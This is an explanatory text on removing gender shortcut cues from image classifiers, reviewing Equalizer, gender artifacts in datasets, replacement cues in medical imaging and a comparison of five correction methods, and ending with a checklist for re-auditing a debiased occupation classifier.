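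Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) trains the classifier on edited images. An image generator changes a photograph slightly until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher, ideally a human expert, judges whether the true class has changed too. If lengthening a doctor's hair makes the classifier predict "nurse", the teacher labels the edited photograph "doctor", and CFKD adds it to the training set with that label.

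### Women also Snowboard

An early attempt to change what a model looks at concerned image captions. Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Women Also Snowboard*, studied a captioning network that tended to choose "man" or "woman" from the surroundings, for example by calling a snowboarder a man. Their corrected version, Equalizer, added two terms to the ordinary loss. For a photograph $I$ of a woman, and a copy $I'$ in which the average colour of the image fills the person's outline, the loss is roughly

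$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + 10\,\big|p(\text{woman} \mid I') - p(\text{man} \mid I')\big| + \frac{p(\text{man} \mid I)}{p(\text{woman} \mid I)}$$

The second term, the confusion loss, pushes the two probabilities together when the person is hidden, and the last term, the confident loss, pushes them apart when the person is visible. The confident loss depends only on the ratio of the two, so probabilities of 0.5 for "woman", 0.2 for "man" and 0.3 for "person" give a fairly low value of 0.4. The network can therefore still predict "person" when the evidence for gender is unclear.

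The next table compares Equalizer with the baseline, with a network trained on equal numbers of men and women, and with versions that have only one of the new terms. The first row and the last two use a test set of 500 women and 500 men, and the others use a larger set with about three men for each woman. The last two rows give pointing-game results, the share of maps whose hottest point fell on the person. Choosing points at random would score 21%.

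| | Baseline | Equal numbers | Confusion loss only | Confident loss only | Equalizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with the wrong gender | 19.3% | 18.3% | 17.4% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| Women: wrong gender | 34.1% | 33.8% | 30.4% | 16.0% | 13.0% |
| Women: right gender | 46.3% | 47.7% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 57.4% |
| Men: wrong gender | 4.2% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| Men: right gender | 75.1% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 67.6% | 59.0% |
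| Grad-CAM peak on the person | 37.0% | 35.8% | 40.4% | 43.8% | 47.5% |
| Occlusion peak on the person | 42.8% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 51.1% | 53.7% |

Equalizer more than halved the errors, partly by using neutral words more often. But even among captions that named a gender, the share that named the right one rose from 58% to 82% for women, though it fell from 95% to 93% for men.

Training on equal numbers of men and women barely helped. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that this balancing does not remove the link between gender and particular objects, such as umbrellas. The confident loss produced most of the gain, although it uses no person masks.

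The maps improved less than the captions. Even with Equalizer, more than half of the Grad-CAM maps peaked somewhere other than on the person, and the captions still showed some reliance on context. Of the human captions that mentioned a person and a motorcycle, 40% described the person as a man, compared with 81% for the baseline and 65% for Equalizer.

The pointing game is still fairly good evidence, because the researchers deliberately kept saliency maps out of the training. Occlusion resembles the confusion loss, since both hide part of the picture. Grad-CAM does not resemble it, yet the two methods showed nearly the same gain (10.5 and 10.9 points).

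Equalizer shouldn't be applied unchanged to an occupation classifier. For the word "woman", the right evidence is the person, though Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge that their model may rely on clothing such as dresses. For the class "doctor", the right evidence is the coat rather than the face, but both lie inside the person's outline. The equivalent correction would hide the face and hair and require the prediction to stay the same, then hide the uniform and equipment and require equal probabilities for "doctor" and "nurse".

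### Cues that replace the first one

Hiding the face leaves a great deal of information about gender in a photograph. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* reports how well models could predict perceived gender from different parts of COCO photographs:

| What the model received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 0.93 |
| The photograph with the person's outline filled in | 0.80 |
| A list of the objects present | 0.75 |
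| The person's silhouette on a black background | 0.75 |
| The photograph with a rectangle over the person | 0.71 |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 0.65 |
| The average red, green and blue of the photograph | 0.58 |

The second row uses the same kind of masking as Equalizer. The gender information left after masking is only a small problem for Equalizer, because the confusion loss penalises any use of it. It is a bigger problem for a correction that only hides a region and then trains on the original labels. If most of the nurses are still women, the network can use their build, their posture or the room to identify them as nurses. However, the models behind these figures were trained to predict gender, so the figures show what information is available, and an occupation classifier may use little of it.

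The researchers also examined a method that trains one network to erase whatever reveals gender to another. Of the pixels it erased, 76.8% were in the background. Erasing pixels at random would have taken roughly 85% from the background, because people covered only about 15% of the area of these photographs on average. The method therefore erased a larger share of the person than of the background, although the researchers conclude that such methods mostly remove the scene. It also erased a fifth of the background, which could contain a hospital bed or other evidence of the task.

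*Intrinsic Bias Identification on Medical Image Datasets* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which one cue apparently replaced another. A classifier for thyroid ultrasound images seemed to use a white vertical line at the edge of the picture. The researchers removed the 5% of training images that scored highest on the feature direction for that line and trained a new model. The new model's heatmaps barely marked the line and instead marked a white dot at the bottom of the picture. However, the paper shows this in only two chosen images, and the researchers did not erase the dot to see whether the diagnosis changed. Saliency maps can also mark a prominent detail such as a bright dot even when the classifier doesn't rely on it. The case is a good reason to look for replacement cues, but it doesn't establish how common they are.

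The evidence from skin lesions is stronger. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) builds on an earlier experiment in which networks separated malignant from benign lesions with an AUROC of 0.86. Networks trained and tested with a black box covering the lesion and at least 70% of the image still reached 0.71. When the researchers also replaced the background with an average image, the AUROC fell to 0.60. The remaining information probably came from the size and position of the box, which depend on the lesion.

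They then labelled seven possible cues, including rulers, ink marks and hair, and found only modest correlations between each one and the diagnosis. Either the networks combine many weak cues, or the important ones were not among the seven. The researchers tried to remove all seven with a method that trains the network to learn features that are useless for detecting them. They tested it on a "trap set" in which the correlations between cues and diagnosis were strong in training and reversed in testing. The correction raised the AUROC of a ResNet-18 from 0.45 to 0.51, which is still no better than guessing. On ordinary photographs from another collection, it raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68.

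### Five corrections with very little data

Delzer and Bender, at TU Berlin, tested DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD under deliberately harsh conditions. They built eight datasets of 1,000 images each, in which a cue matched the label for 98% of the images in one or both classes. The smallest subgroup had eight training images and two validation images. The cues were background brightness, the opacity of a watermark on smiling faces, the colour cast of tissue samples from two hospitals, and the gender of people being classified as blond or not. In a ninth dataset, of ovarian follicles, size correlated naturally with maturity.

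They trained one ResNet-18 on each dataset and applied every correction to it, using the true subgroup labels where a method needed them. In the table, average group accuracy is the plain average of the four subgroup accuracies. The first two columns of figures are means over the nine datasets, calculated from the published results. The last two show worst-group accuracy for blond hair, one for when the gender cue was tied to both classes and one for when it was tied to only one class.

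| Correction | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Blond hair, both classes | Blond hair, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% | 38.2% | 40.6% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% | 35.8% | 41.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 39.4% | 43.0% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 38.8% | 55.8% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 55.8% | 66.1% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 52.1% | 67.9% |

Delzer and Bender conclude that CFKD was the most consistent method and the only one to improve blond-hair recognition substantially. That is true of average group accuracy, but RR-ClArC did about as well for the worst subgroup. CFKD also failed on one of the tissue datasets, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

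The comparison favours CFKD because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which judged four edited versions of every image. A human expert would have to make about 4,000 judgements to do the same for 1,000 images. Bender also led the work that introduced CFKD. DFR had to reuse training images that the network had mostly memorised, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably weakened it. The ranking may well change with more data.

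The settings of each method were hard to choose because a rare subgroup might have only two validation images. A model that is right half the time on such a subgroup has a one in four chance of classifying both images correctly, so a developer who tries 20 unrelated settings will almost certainly find one that gets both right. On the follicles, the researchers used validation accuracy to choose a P-ClArC model with an average group accuracy of 76.6%, although another setting would have given 81.1%.

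Every method except CFKD requires labels showing which images contain the cue, so Delzer and Bender also tried to get these labels from SpRAy, which groups similar saliency maps. The labels were almost perfect for background brightness. For one version of the watermark data, SpRAy put 30 images in a rare subgroup, but only 20% of them belonged there. For gender, it produced no usable labels and often grouped the maps by background colour instead. Even when SpRAy worked, a person usually had to outline the groups by hand. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC left the follicle classifier at 68.8%, below its 72.5% before any correction. A developer who wants to correct for gender will therefore probably have to label the photographs manually.

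### Why a map loses value as a training target

If a developer has trained a network to have low saliency on the face, a map with low saliency there shows mainly that the training worked. Before this correction, a change in the map would have been a sign that the network's reasoning had changed. Afterwards, it is a weaker sign, because training on the loss function changes the map directly and can do so even if the reasoning stays the same.

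A gradient map and a face-swap test can disagree because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, while swapping a man's face for a woman's changes thousands of pixels by a large amount. A network may hardly respond to the tiny change and still reverse its prediction after the swap. More generally, a developer can make a model's maps look acceptable without a matching change in its behaviour. The auditor should therefore ask which maps, masks and images the developer used in the correction, and use different ones in the new audit.

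### What to check in the second audit

1. Collect fresh photographs that the developer used neither for training nor for choosing settings, preferably from a different source. Include enough female doctors and male nurses to measure their accuracy properly, since two per subgroup tell the auditor almost nothing.

2. Compare subgroup accuracy before and after the correction, and report all four figures as well as the gap. A gap that closes because the network now misclassifies more male doctors is not much of an improvement. If the model can decline to answer or use a neutral word, count those cases separately.

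3. Compute maps with an attribution method that the correction did not use. If the developer penalised input gradients, occlusion is a sensible choice. Use the same photographs and map settings for both models.

4. Repeat the edits that confirmed the original cue. Swapping the face and hair should now change the class scores much less than before, and removing the coat or stethoscope should change them at least as much. If neither edit matters and the model is still accurate, it must be using something else.

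5. Search for that replacement cue even if the earlier checks look good. One way is to cover the uniform and equipment, as Bissoto and colleagues covered the lesions, and see whether the debiased model can still tell doctors from nurses. If it can, the auditor can cover the face, the rest of the body and the background in turn to find out where the information comes from. An edit that swaps the suspected cue for a natural alternative should then confirm the result.
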